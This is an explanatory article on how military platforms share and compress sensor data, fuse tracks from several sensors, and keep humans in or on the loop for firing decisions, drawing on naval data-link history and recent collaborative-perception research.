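# How military machines share sensor data and defend an area together, and how far they can be trusted to do it

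## What does it mean for military machines to collaborate?

Military machines collaborate when they exchange sensor data directly, combine it into one picture of an area, and divide the work of watching or defending that area among themselves. People supervise the machines but no longer relay each message between them. The machines, called platforms if they carry sensors, weapons or both, may be ships, aircraft, vehicles, drones or fixed installations such as radars. Platforms exchange formatted messages over a data link, a radio connection such as NATO's Link 16.

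Collaboration between military machines predates the current interest in drones. When the US Navy designed a computer network for fleet air defence in the 1950s, its designers had to settle how much of the decision to fire a weapon should pass to the computers along with the data.

### A base, three sensors and two launchers

Suppose a military base has a radar on a ten-metre mast, a circling drone with a camera, and an acoustic sensor (a set of microphones that picks up engine noise). Two launchers at opposite ends of the base hold small missiles, called interceptors, that destroy incoming aircraft. One night an unidentified aircraft approaches at low altitude.

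The radar measures the object's range and bearing but reveals little about what it is. The camera shows its shape and direction but gives no reliable distance. The microphones give only a rough direction, and they give it late, because engine noise takes almost nine seconds to travel three kilometres. A computer uses successive readings, or measurements, of the same object to build a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position and motion. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. It depends on registration, the alignment of the sensors' clocks and coordinates, which navies call gridlock. If the drone's navigation is off by a few hundred metres, the base's display may show one aircraft as two.

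The crew also has to find out whose aircraft it is. An IFF (identification friend or foe) system sends the aircraft a radio query and waits for a coded reply. A correct reply identifies the aircraft as friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may be friendly too. *History of BGAAWC/FACT* (Lee, Lundy and Krill, 2002), an account of the US Navy's long effort to link its ships' air defences, notes that an aircraft returning with battle damage may have lost its radio and may fly in a way that looks hostile. Shooting it down would be friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

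### Why area defence drives the idea

A launcher with its own sensor can provide point defence, the protection of a single site or ship. Area defence protects a region and everything in it, but the curvature of the Earth limits how far away a radar can detect low-flying targets. Over flat ground, a radar's horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. For the base's ten-metre mast and a cruise missile at 300 feet (about 91 metres), the horizon is about 52 kilometres. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about three and a half minutes, and hills or buildings shorten the warning further. In that time the defenders must detect the missile, start tracking it, check that it isn't a friendly aircraft and choose a launcher, and the interceptor must reach it.

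The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for the US Congress, has applied the same geometry to a whole country. According to Breaking Defense's *Costs of cruise missile defence may top benefits, suggests CBO* (2021), an unbroken warning perimeter around the contiguous United States against missiles at 300 feet would take 150 ground radar sites. Drones at 60,000 feet each cover more area, so 23 orbits would be enough, though keeping those orbits filled would take 64 aircraft. Either way, the defender has to combine data from many sensors.

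Small drones pose a different problem because no one kind of sensor is enough to deal with them. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a study of how to defend military installations, lists radar, radio-signal detection and acoustic detection among the available means. It concludes that no single system would give full protection and that layers of several sensors and countermeasures do best. This supports having more than one sensor, but whether the sensors should also be tightly linked depends on how much linking them gains at each step.

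### Five steps of integration

At the lowest level of collaboration, a person relays a report. The radar operator sees an echo, works out where it is and telephones the launcher crew. Ships exchanged track reports by voice during the Second World War. People do everything except the sensing. They judge whether the echo is real, identify it, convert its position into terms the other crew can use, and decide whether to fire. Each report takes time, and a busy operator can pass on only a few.

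Machines that share tracks take over the relaying. Each platform builds tracks from its own sensors and sends them over a data link, such as the older naval Link 11. To avoid duplicate reports, only the ship with the best track of an aircraft reports it. Lee and colleagues recount that under the early rule for choosing the best track, the first ship to report an aircraft kept the job until another ship's quality score was two levels higher. The scoring suited rotating radars, and when cruisers with the much more accurate Aegis system joined the fleet in 1983, the rule often excluded their data. The Navy had to add a setting that capped the other ships' scores. Identification stayed largely manual. An operator compared IFF replies, position, course and speed for each track, often with more than a hundred tracks on the screen, most of them airliners.

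Platforms can go a step further and share the measurements themselves, or features, which are compact numerical descriptions that a neural network extracts from sensor data. Suppose a hill hides the approaching aircraft from the base's radar every few seconds, and the microphones pick it up only faintly. Neither sensor alone can hold a track, but their combined measurements may be enough for a composite track, which draws on several platforms at once. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability does this for ships' radars. An operator can check a shared track by calling the ship that reported it. With a composite track, the operator still judges what it is and what to do about it, but has less to check it against because software has already combined the platforms' data.

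Machines can also divide tasks, which engineers call task allocation. In the example, software sends the camera drone towards the noise that the microphones picked up while the radar goes on searching elsewhere. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, built a simulated prototype for a very similar case, a group of surveillance drones around a small temporary base. In normal conditions the drones select their sensors, coordinate their flight paths and choose what to send to the base commander. The commander steps in when the drones detect an anomaly or meet a situation they cannot handle. This handover is the weak point, because a commander who has had little to do for hours has little idea of what is going on and has to catch up when time is shortest.

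In the last of the five steps, the machines coordinate engagements. An engagement is the firing of a weapon at a target, from the decision to the result. Software works out which of the two launchers has the better chance against each aircraft, so that they do not both fire at one and leave another alone. It may also arrange an engagement on remote data, in which a launcher uses another platform's sensor to fire at a target and guide the interceptor towards it. The US Navy practised an early form of this in the 1980s, when a ship fired using an Aegis cruiser's track and switched on its own fire-control radar only for the final part of the missile's flight. Later software for the fleet compared all available ships and recommended a schedule of which should fire and when, but officers made the decision. The same calculation could instead trigger the launch directly.

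The steps measure how closely the machines are linked, not how much they do without people. The Dutch drones divide their work with hardly any human help and carry no weapons. Two ships can coordinate a missile engagement to the second while an officer approves every shot.

### Who decides to fire

The usual terms for human involvement describe a person's place in a decision loop. A person is in the loop if each engagement needs that person's approval, on the loop if the person can watch and stop an engagement that would otherwise go ahead, and out of the loop if neither is true. The on-the-loop arrangement has a precedent among human crews. *Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 1999) describes a naval exercise in which fighter pilots were tracking F-111 aircraft when a controller aboard ship sent the pilots towards targets that did not exist. The Navy afterwards adopted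 "command by negation", under which crews could engage at will unless a commander told them otherwise.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons slightly differently. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if the system can select and engage targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. Such a system is operator-supervised if the operator can intervene and halt engagements. A semi-autonomous system engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches semi-autonomous roughly to "in the loop" and operator-supervised to "on the loop".

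"Semi-autonomous" does not exactly match "in the loop". A specific target group can be a particular flight of aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. If six drones approach the base together, the operator may select all six at once, and the launchers still count as semi-autonomous when they fire at the drones one after another. Under a strict reading of "in the loop", the operator would have to approve each of the six separately.

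A group of machines can therefore be autonomous in flying and sensing but not in firing, because a designer can set the human role for each function separately. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so it does not limit how freely the base's camera drone and microphones operate. Even for the launchers, a semi-autonomous system may find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator chooses the targets. The base could automate everything up to that choice and hold the launchers until somebody approves. It could also put the operator on the loop, supervising weapons that select their own targets. The directive allows this without the senior review that other autonomous weapons need if the weapons are defending occupied installations against sudden or massed attacks and the targets are equipment,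 not people.

A system's capabilities do not determine its category. The maker of the Altius drone has marketed it as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target.

The loop terms are useful as long as they describe who can stop what, though some writers would drop them altogether. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that "loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which people do not have even over existing conventional weapons, and that the judgment that matters is the one people make when they authorise force beforehand. The objection partly applies to the base, where an operator who has three minutes' warning and sees a composite track but not its inputs may add little by pressing a button. But requiring the operator's approval still gives a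 person a chance to refuse at that point, which authorisation given hours earlier does not.

### Swarms, orchestrated fleets and mass launches

Strictly speaking, a swarm is a group of drones that adjust to each other's actions, though people often use the word for any large number of drones. If the base had six camera drones and one of them had to land, the other five would spread out to close the gap without being told to. In an orchestrated fleet, one operator gives tasks to a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles through software called an orchestrator. If the operator asks for a watch on the north road, the software picks a drone and a ground vehicle to do it. In a mass launch, many drones fly at the same time, each on its own route or under its own pilot, and losing half of them doesn't change what the rest do.

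A mass launch, a swarm and an orchestrated fleet can look alike on a radar screen. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 drone strike on airfields deep inside Russia, seems closest to a mass launch. Just Security describes operators choosing the final targets on their screens and drones that could adjust their own flight after losing the radio signal. It doesn't describe any drone reacting to another. The difference matters most when something fails. A fault in one drone of a mass launch stays with that drone, whereas in a swarm the neighbouring drones may respond to it. An orchestrated fleet may lose all coordination if its orchestrator runs in one place and that place goes down.

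### From naval data links to machine-to-machine proposals

That last weakness shaped the earliest design. In 1955 Commander Irvin McNally of the US Navy was serving on a study of continental air defence, whose model was SAGE, a system that ran on enormous vacuum-tube computers. At sea, a computer of that size would have needed a special command ship, and McNally saw that losing this ship would leave the whole task force blind. According to Boslaugh's *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, he proposed instead to put transistorised computers on every larger warship and join them by an automatic radio link. The computers would share out the tracking, rank the threats and recommend a ship and weapon for each, but they would not pull the firing key. The Navy tested the system in October 1961 on a carrier and two frigates, according to the Computer History Museum.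 ETHW's *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO* describes officers who did not accept the assurance about the firing key and told the project office that they would take their new ships to sea but leave the system switched off.

The links did not work as well as the plans assumed. In fleet exercises in the 1970s, friendly forces still often engaged each other, and in 1977 the Navy began the programme that later led to the Cooperative Engagement Capability. By the end of the century the idea had grown into a general doctrine. *Network Centric Warfare* (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998) presented it in the journal of the US Naval Institute, and a book of the same name followed a year later. The doctrine's central claim was that dispersed forces with a shared picture could "self-synchronise", using that picture and the commander's intent to coordinate without waiting for detailed orders.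 The doctrine was mainly about people and organisations, and even its advocates warned that closer linking is not always better. In a reply, *War Isn't A Rational Business*, the Marine colonel Hammes attacked the prediction that networks would give their owner total dominance, and objected that its support came from studies of business.

The US Air Force's research laboratory wanted software to handle more of the coordination. Space Daily's *Future Concepts For Network-Centric Command And Control Operations* (2005) describes an "Embedded Attack Commander", a program on each aircraft that would answer requests arriving over the data link. An aircraft with incomplete data on a target could briefly use a neighbour's sensor without either pilot arranging it, unless the neighbour's pilot had set that sensor to private. The software would also work out which aircraft had the best weapon, sensor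 or fuel state for an attack, and resolve legal issues and rules of engagement. The laboratory called these plans an enormous challenge that depended on far more automation than existed. Two decades later, the Pentagon is building a command around uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is to reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027.

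## What do the machines send each other, and how is it made small enough?

An aircraft that uses a neighbour's sensor, as in the US Air Force's 2005 plans, has to receive that sensor's data by radio. The neighbour could send a whole image or a message of a few dozen bytes. The short message arrives much sooner, but the receiver can do less with it.

### Raw data, features, detections and tracks

The camera drone circling the base has four options for what to send. One is raw data, the image as the camera recorded it. The base can then run any software on the image, search it later for something nobody was looking for at the time, or show it to a person.

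The drone can instead process the image partway and send features, which are arrays of numbers that a neural network computes from the image. The network works in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new array. Early layers respond to edges and textures, later ones to whole objects. The drone runs the first few layers and transmits the resulting array, and a computer at the base runs the rest. The base can first merge the array with features from another platform, but it cannot recover whatever the drone's layers discarded.

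If the drone runs the whole network itself, it can send detections. A detection gives the type, position and size of one object in one image, with a confidence score. The base can compare detections from several drones, but it gets no information about objects the drone's network missed. Lastly, the drone can follow an object through successive images and send a track, from which the base can estimate where the object will be a second later. The individual readings behind the track stay on the drone, which makes the track harder to combine statistically with other platforms' tracks.

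### A data budget for a slow link

If the drone's link to the base carries one million bits a second (1 Mbit/s), it can send 125,000 bytes a second, since a byte is eight bits. At that rate, a 2.5-megabyte image takes 20 seconds to send, and the same image compressed to 48.5 kilobytes takes 0.39 seconds. Both image sizes come from a US Army test reported by Army Recognition. A track message of 50 bytes would take 0.4 milliseconds.

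*Fleets Need a Context Plane* (Liu and Wu, 2026) gives sizes for all four kinds of data in UAV3D, a simulated dataset in which five drones photograph the same area from about 60 metres up. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres every second, so each delay corresponds to a distance travelled.

| Message | Size | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Distance flown meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
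| Raw images, UAV3D | 5.4 MB | 43 s | 10.8 km |
| Raw image, Army test | 2.5 MB | 20 s | 5 km |
| Features, complete, UAV3D | 655 kB | 5.2 s | 1.3 km |
| Compressed image, Army test | 48.5 kB | 0.39 s | 97 m |
| Features, trimmed to 2%, UAV3D | 13 kB | 0.1 s | 26 m |
| Detections, UAV3D | about 1 kB | 8 ms | 2 m |
| Tracks, UAV3D | 0.24 kB | 2 ms | 0.5 m |
| One track message (assumed) | 50 bytes | 0.4 ms | 0.1 m |

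Real links send data more slowly, because error correction, message headers and other users take up part of the capacity. Even so, with 50-byte messages the base could update a hundred tracks every second using only 4% of the link's capacity. A single raw image would take 20 to 43 seconds to arrive, and the base has only three and a half minutes' warning of a low-flying missile. It could receive about five to ten images in that time, and the missile would fly at least five kilometres while each one was being sent.

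### Compression for a particular task

Task-oriented compression discards data that a particular piece of software does not use, much as JPEG and similar formats discard detail that the human eye hardly notices. The Army test drew on a method that *Deep Compressive Offloading* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2020) presented for phones and other weak devices that pass their work to a powerful server.

The method leaves an existing recognition network unchanged and adds an encoder on the device and a decoder on the server. The encoder is a single layer that turns each four-by-four block of pixels into a few numbers, so even a phone can run it quickly. The decoder is a much larger network that rebuilds the image from those numbers.

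Training has two stages. In the first, a computer adjusts the encoder E and the decoder G over many images to make each rebuilt image G(E(x)) resemble the original image x, by reducing ‖x − G(E(x))‖². (The full version adds constraints that keep different images from getting nearly the same code.) In the second stage, the computer also feeds both images to the recognition network and compares the network's outputs at every layer before the final answer. If Cⱼ is the output of layer j, the added penalty is the sum of ‖Cⱼ(G(E(x))) − Cⱼ(x)‖² over those layers. This penalizes compression errors that change the outputs much more than errors that hardly affect them, so the encoder learns to use its few numbers for the cues that the recognition network uses. Yao and colleagues left out the final answer because very different images can produce the same answer, so training on it would conflict with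 the first stage. Neither stage needs labeled images.

After training, the device rounds the encoder's output to a small set of values and gives the most common values the shortest codes. The server decodes the message and runs the recognition network on the result.

In one experiment, a Google Pixel phone sorted small photographs into a thousand categories. Running the whole neural network on the phone took more than 650 milliseconds, and sending the uncompressed image over fast Wi-Fi took about 60. The method developed by Yao and colleagues took about 10. JPEG reduced accuracy by about 14% when it compressed the images to a twenty-fifth of their size, while Yao and colleagues report a loss of at most 1% across their tests. But naming the main subject of a small photograph is easier than finding a distant vehicle in a wide scene, so the 1% figure may not hold for a surveillance drone.

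### The Army's result and the standards that followed

The U.S. Army's *New Method Accelerates AI Decision-Making* (2021) reports a trial of this approach in which researchers sent an image from a device at White Sands Missile Range to a server in Massachusetts and found the compression four times as effective as the current image standard. The sample picture printed by Army Recognition had shrunk to about 2% of its original size. According to its caption, credited to the Army, the information needed for detection survived, but an orange traffic cone lost its colour. The announcement gave no accuracy figure for the picture, so the measured support for the claim comes from the earlier work with phones.

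The encoder was working correctly when it turned the cone grey, because the recognition software evidently did not depend on colour. But the base could not have used the compressed image later to find out whether orange cones marked a safe path.

Since then, the main effort to make such compression work across different makers' equipment has come from the Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG), the body behind most common video formats. *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (Eimon, Adzic and colleagues, 2025) describes its two projects. Video Coding for Machines still sends a video, but the encoder drops frames in which nothing relevant changes, lowers the resolution where it can and removes background. Feature Coding for Machines sends the array of numbers produced by a neural network's first layers. That array can be larger than the original image, so a learned transform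 shrinks it first. The encoder then removes the least useful parts, rounds the numbers, arranges them as a flat picture and compresses it with an ordinary video codec. The receiver reverses these steps and runs the rest of the network.

Eimon and colleagues tested object tracking in video and found that feature coding at 406 kbit/s matched the accuracy of conventional video at 9,961 kbit/s. The base's 1 Mbit/s link could carry two of these feature streams, while one conventional video stream would need ten such links. They also found that an older codec already built into many devices did almost as well inside the scheme as the newest one, which would make the scheme cheaper to adopt. The tests used standard test videos, with no interference on the link.

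SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column* reports that MPEG's 156th meeting, in Hangzhou, advanced the video standard to a final draft and the feature standard to the stage just before that. The column gives a civilian example of a possible use, in which several drones share a wireless link while inspecting wind turbines.

Military radio links can fade or fail halfway through a message, so a fixed compression level may not suit them. *Progressive Learned Image Compression for Machine Perception* (2025) presents a codec that lets a receiver decode an image in stages. The detector can run on a coarse image from the first part of the message, and any data that arrives later refines that image.

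### Early, intermediate and late fusion

When several platforms observe the same scene, the receiver has to combine their data, in addition to the data being compressed for sending. Researchers call this combined sensing collaborative perception and distinguish three kinds by the stage at which the data are combined. Platforms share raw data in early fusion, features extracted from that data in intermediate fusion, and finished detections in late fusion.

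Suppose a truck stands behind a building so that one drone sees only its front and another only its rear. If neither view is enough for a detection, late fusion has nothing to combine. Early fusion would give one network both halves of the truck, but the drones would have to send every pixel. With intermediate fusion, each drone sends the partial pattern that the first layers of its network found, and the two patterns together may be enough. *MCOP* (2025), a study of drones that jointly map occupied space, notes that late fusion saves bandwidth but often amplifies the noise that has built up in each drone's processing.

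Platforms can combine features from different viewpoints only if the features refer to the same places. Each platform therefore projects its features onto a shared overhead map of the ground, divided into cells. In the UAV3D tests, each cell holds 80 two-byte numbers, so a complete 655-kilobyte map has about 4,100 cells, most of them empty ground.

### Choosing which regions to send

*Where2comm* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) presents the best-known method for sending only the useful cells, developed at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutions and tested on cars and drones. Each platform first gives every cell a score between 0 and 1 for how confident it is that the cell contains an object. It subtracts each score from 1 to get a request map, which is high wherever the platform has found nothing and might have missed something. The sender multiplies its own confidence in each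 cell by the receiver's request for that cell, then transmits the features of the cells with the highest products until it reaches the bandwidth limit.

If the sender's confidence in a cell is 0.9 and the receiver's is 0.1, the product is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, and the cell goes near the top of the list. The product is only 0.09 if both have a confidence of 0.9, because the receiver has already detected the object, or if both have 0.1, because the sender has no useful data to send. In the first round no requests have arrived, so every platform broadcasts its highest-confidence cells together with its request map. In later rounds, platforms send data only to those that can use it. The receiver's network gives more weight to features from cells in which the sender's confidence was high.

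Hu and colleagues tested their method on three simulated datasets and a real one, recorded by a car and a roadside sensor. On their simulated drones the method matched the best earlier accuracy with about 5,100 times less data, and on the real road data with 105 times less. Both ratios somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because the earlier systems sent complete feature maps and none of the systems compared used further compression. Much of the saving therefore comes from leaving out empty ground. But the road result shows that selecting what to send works outside a simulator, at least for two stations observing traffic.

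### What drone teams gain from sharing

Most later systems continued to send features. *Is Intermediate Fusion All You Need for UAV-based Collaborative Perception?* (2025), from a group in China, proposed that drones send compact predictions instead. The receiver merges these into its own features rather than its finished detections, so it can still compare them with its half-processed data.

Several of the same researchers extended this in *Uncertainty-Driven Efficient Communication for UAV-Based Collaborative Perception* (Hao, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which adds to each prediction a measure of how uncertain it is. They argue that earlier methods help a drone find objects it has missed but do little about objects it has wrongly reported. Suppose a drone's network mistakes a shadow for a car with a score of 0.6, and anything above 0.5 counts as a detection. Under the Where2comm rule, the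 drone's request for help in that cell is only 0.4. The new measure is highest at the threshold, where the network is least sure, and gives the cell an uncertainty of 0.97 out of 1.

They tested the method on two tasks. In the first, a simulation, four drones over road junctions predicted where vehicles would move, and were scored from 0 to 1 on the overlap between the predicted and true positions. The second task was to detect objects in real recordings from one drone and two road vehicles. It was scored by average precision, a percentage that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms.

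| Shared data | Data rate, simulated drones | Overlap, simulated drones | Precision, real drone and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.326 | not given |
| Raw data | about 1,000 Mbit/s | 0.545 | 58.2% |
| Features (best earlier result) | about 100 Mbit/s | 0.540 | 34.8% |
| Predictions, ordinary late fusion | about 0.01 Mbit/s | 0.514 | 26.6% |
| Predictions with uncertainty | about 0.01 Mbit/s | 0.535 | 36.2% |

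In the simulation, the last method came close to raw data with a hundred-thousandth of the traffic. It would use 1% of the base's link, which could not carry the features or the images. Even ordinary late fusion captured most of the benefit of cooperating. On the real recordings, sharing raw data did better than the alternatives by 22 percentage points, and every method that sent less lost a large part of what the sensors had picked up. The simulated and real tests used different tasks, so the difference in results can't be put down to simulation alone, but it is a reason not to plan a real network around the simulated figures.

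The uncertainty measure contributes less to the gain than you would expect from the method's name. When Hao and colleagues added the measure's classification part to the requests, the overlap rose from 0.496 to 0.501. Having the sender prioritize cells that contain objects, much as Where2comm does, raised it further to 0.519.

How much to send also depends on the mission. Using an existing fusion network and the UAV3D data, Liu and Wu measured an average precision of 0.185 for one drone alone and 0.371 for five drones that shared everything. Cutting the shared features to a tenth lowered precision by only 0.02. At 5%, the team kept 58% of the gain from cooperating. At 1%, precision fell by 0.24, to below that of a single drone, possibly because the network had not been trained on such sparse input. Within 32 metres of a target the drones were following, sharing 5 to 10% of the data worked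 as well as sharing all of it.

The best number of partners also changed with the data budget. At 2% of full sharing, a drone scored 7.7 points higher when it took all its data from two others than when it spread the same amount over four. At 25%, using four was better by 4.8 points. A rule fixed before take-off would therefore be wrong for part of any flight in which radio conditions changed. Liu and Wu propose that each drone broadcast a short status message ten times a second, with its position, battery level, link quality and a coarse map of what it can see, so that software on every drone can keep adjusting what that drone sends. The evidence comes from 80 simulated scenes and one network. *HydraCollab* (2026), a related method that its designers tested on road traffic, sends features for some regions and finished detections for others.

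Even the trimmed features are a lot of data for a slow radio. Five drones that each send separately to the four others use 20 links and produce a total of 13.1 megabytes for every set of images. Sending all of that over a single shared channel of 1 Mbit/s takes 105 seconds, and sending 5% of it still takes more than five seconds. Sending only the detections would take about 0.16 seconds.

Real recordings of drone teams remain scarce. *CARNet* (2026), a method for matching objects between drones' cameras, lists several benchmarks for multi-drone perception. One of them, V2U4Real, is a real dataset of a road vehicle cooperating with a drone.

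### Sending fewer messages

A platform can also save bandwidth by staying silent. The US Army's research laboratory worked on this for distributed hypothesis testing, in which a group of sensors works out together which of several explanations fits their observations. At the base, the explanations might be that the approaching aircraft is an airliner, a light aircraft or a drone. Each sensor gives each explanation a number, called a belief, and updates it using its own observations and the beliefs it receives from its neighbours.

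In *Communication Constrained Learning With Uncertain Models*, Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2020) have sensors learn what an airliner or a drone looks or sounds like from a limited number of examples, and the calculation takes account of how few there were. Earlier methods assumed that every sensor already had an exact model. They also changed the rule for transmitting, so that a sensor sends its belief in an explanation only if it has taken in new information.

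The U.S. Army's *Army researchers enhance communications for multi-agent teaming* (2020) says the method greatly reduces communication overhead but gives no figure. In the same article, Hare calls it "a very theoretical effort", and a colleague says the laboratory's work on such teams is still in its infancy.

But if the microphones stop transmitting, the base cannot tell whether they have heard nothing new or their radio has failed. Regular status messages solve this while using little bandwidth. In Liu and Wu's prototype, each message is 180 bytes, so sending ten a second uses about 1.4% of a 1 Mbit/s link. The software treats the link as degraded after three missed messages and the drone as gone after ten.

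### Features that do not match or line up

Any platform that knows the message format can interpret a track, but only a network trained to use a feature can interpret it. If the base installs a new version of its network and the drone keeps the old one, the numbers may arrive intact and still be useless. MPEG's feature standard doesn't solve this problem, because it covers how to compress and rebuild the array, and the numbers inside still depend on the network that produced them. SIGMM Records lists as an open question whether a ground station can upgrade its model and stay compatible with drones already in use. An alliance whose members buy drones from different makers and update them at different times would face this problem constantly. Sending predictions with their uncertainty avoids most of the problem, because a position and an object type mean the same thing whichever network or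 sensor produced them.

Shared features also have to be placed correctly on the map. Hu and colleagues added random errors to the positions that the simulated drones reported. One earlier method did worse than a drone working alone once the typical error exceeded 0.4 metres, and another did worse once it exceeded 0.5 metres. Where2comm also lost accuracy but remained more accurate than the lone drone up to 0.6 metres, the largest error tested. A drone that loses satellite navigation can easily misjudge its position by more than that.

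Delay misplaces features in much the same way. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour moves more than five metres in the 0.39 seconds that the Army's compressed image would take to cross the slow link. A track includes a velocity, so the receiver can use it to estimate where the truck is now. A single map of features has no velocity, so the receiver needs either a sequence of maps or a network trained to correct for the delay. Liu and Wu mention one such correction, SyncNet, but did not test over a real radio.

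People cannot read features. Eimon and colleagues count this as an advantage, because an outsider who intercepts the data does not see the picture. It is a drawback for an officer who wants to check why the software reports a hostile aircraft, and for investigators after a mistaken shot. A task-oriented image is easier to inspect but may mislead, as the grey cone did. The drone could store the original image and deliver it after landing. That would help investigators only if the drone came back, and it would not help the officer at the time. *An Efficient Adaptive Compression Method for Human Perception and Machine Vision Tasks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format that serves human viewers and several kinds of software from the same compressed data. Some version of this seems worth the extra bandwidth in a weapon system, at least for the few images on which an engagement depends.

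### Learned features in military service

The systems in service with a published record, such as Link 11 and the Cooperative Engagement Capability, mostly send tracks or radar measurements. Researchers have got as far as sending learned features between real robots over real radios. *NeuroMesh* (2026) ran collaborative perception on a team of three flying and ground robots linked by small mesh radios, for tasks such as estimating depth and picking out chairs.

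*Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors for Soldier Health Monitoring* (2026) describes a European military project that is closer in setting. Sensors worn by soldiers would do a first analysis themselves, then send either summarised features or selected raw data to a server. The project monitors soldiers' health, though, and its features need not come from a neural network.

None of this work documents a fielded military system that shares learned features between platforms. Such a system may still exist, since armed forces have little reason to publish what their data links carry.

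## How do reports from several sensors become one set of tracks?

A computer that receives measurements or tracks from several platforms has to turn them into a list with one entry for each real object. It converts the reports to common coordinates and a common clock, works out which reports belong to the same object, combines them, and decides when to start or end a track.

### Registration

A radar measures range and bearing from its own antenna. To place an object on a shared map, the computer needs the antenna's position and orientation and the time of the measurement. A pointing error of one degree shifts an object 20 kilometres away by about 350 metres. The platforms also need the same model of the Earth's shape. In *Systems-of-Systems Network Engineering*, Bath and Miller (2012) write that agreeing on a message format is not enough. Engineers must also specify, among other things,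 the Earth model and the accuracy of gridlock, which is the alignment of the platforms' coordinate frames. Both worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability originated.

Even well-registered sensors drift out of alignment over time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, lists temperature changes, wear and firmware updates as causes. The computer can allow for drift by treating each measurement as slightly less accurate than the sensor's specification. It can also estimate the misalignment. If the base's camera drone places every aircraft 200 metres north of where the radar does, the drone's recorded position is probably wrong, and the computer can subtract this constant error, which engineers call a bias.

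Accurate timing matters as much as accurate coordinates. In one of the textbook's examples, a radar takes a measurement at 1.000 seconds and the message arrives at 1.030 seconds. An aircraft at 900 kilometres an hour moves 7.5 metres in between, so the computer has to use the time of measurement, not the time of arrival. It keeps a short history of its estimates so that, when a message arrives late, it can go back to the moment of measurement, insert the reading and recalculate everything after it.

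Reports from the base's microphones need a further correction because sound travels slowly. A drone three kilometres away, flying at 180 kilometres an hour, covers about 440 metres before its sound reaches the microphones. Their time stamps record when the sound arrived, not when the engine made it. To correct for the delay, the computer needs an estimate of the drone's distance, which the microphones alone may not provide.

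### Matching reports to objects

Most radar echoes look alike, so the computer has to match them to aircraft mainly by position. It predicts where each tracked aircraft should be now and looks for new readings close to that prediction. The maximum distance allowed for a match depends on the errors in both the prediction and the reading.

Suppose sensor A places an aircraft 100 metres along a line, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, and sensor B places one at 112 metres, with a standard deviation of 20 metres. (About two thirds of a sensor's readings fall within one standard deviation of the true value.) If the two errors are unrelated, their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up to 100 + 400 = 500. The difference between two readings of the same aircraft then has a standard deviation of 22.4 metres, and is less than 58 metres 99% of the time. These two readings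 are 12 metres apart, so they may well come from the same aircraft.

Engineers call this test gating. In general, the computer calculates d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ), where z is the new reading, ẑ is the predicted reading, and S is the covariance matrix of their difference, which extends variance to several dimensions. It rejects the match if d² exceeds a threshold. At the 99% level, the threshold is 6.63 for one measured quantity and 9.21 for two, such as range and bearing. In the example, d² is 12²/500, or 0.29.

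In a crowded sky, several readings may pass the test for several tracks. The simplest method, global nearest neighbour, picks the set of pairings with the smallest total distance. It works well when aircraft are far apart, but it keeps only one set even when another is almost as likely. Probabilistic data association updates each track with a weighted mixture of the candidate readings and raises the track's stated error if the candidates disagree. Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps several complete explanations of the readings and drops the unlikely ones as more readings arrive. Both take more computing than global nearest neighbour.

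*Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (Bath, 2002) describes what happens when matching fails. If two aircraft fly close together, their tracks can exchange readings. After such a track swap, the wrong aircraft may be labelled "hostile", and the crew may fire a missile at it. Stricter matching makes swaps rarer but produces more dual tracks, in which one aircraft appears as two. Dual tracks can lead the crew to fire twice at one target, and they make operators trust the display less.

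More accurate predictions reduce both kinds of error, and frequent updates make predictions more accurate. Bath calculated how far a manoeuvring aircraft might be from its predicted position. When the maximum time since the last measurement rose from 2 to 14 seconds, that distance tripled for a sensor accurate to 1,200 feet (366 metres) and grew fivefold for one accurate to 30 feet. Lost messages have a similar effect. Bath put the tolerable loss at between 0.1% and 1%, and many military radio networks of the time lost more than that.

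The network can also match each new reading directly to the shared track, which draws on every sensor. This helps slow radars most. An airborne early-warning radar that updates rarely may confuse two aircraft if it works alone. Bath estimated that matching its readings to a track that also contains a fast fire-control radar's data can cut the risk of confusing them by a factor of ten or more. But the method needs good registration. If a bias is larger than the track's uncertainty, each sensor should build its own track first, because a sensor's bias does not make its own readings disagree with each other.

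### Weighting and combining the reports

Once the computer has decided that A and B observed the same aircraft, it averages their readings and gives the more accurate one more weight. For unrelated errors, the best weight is the inverse of the variance, 1/σ², also called the precision. A has a precision of 1/100 = 0.01 and B has 1/400 = 0.0025, so A counts four times as much:

x = (100 × 0.01 + 112 × 0.0025) / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 102.4 metres

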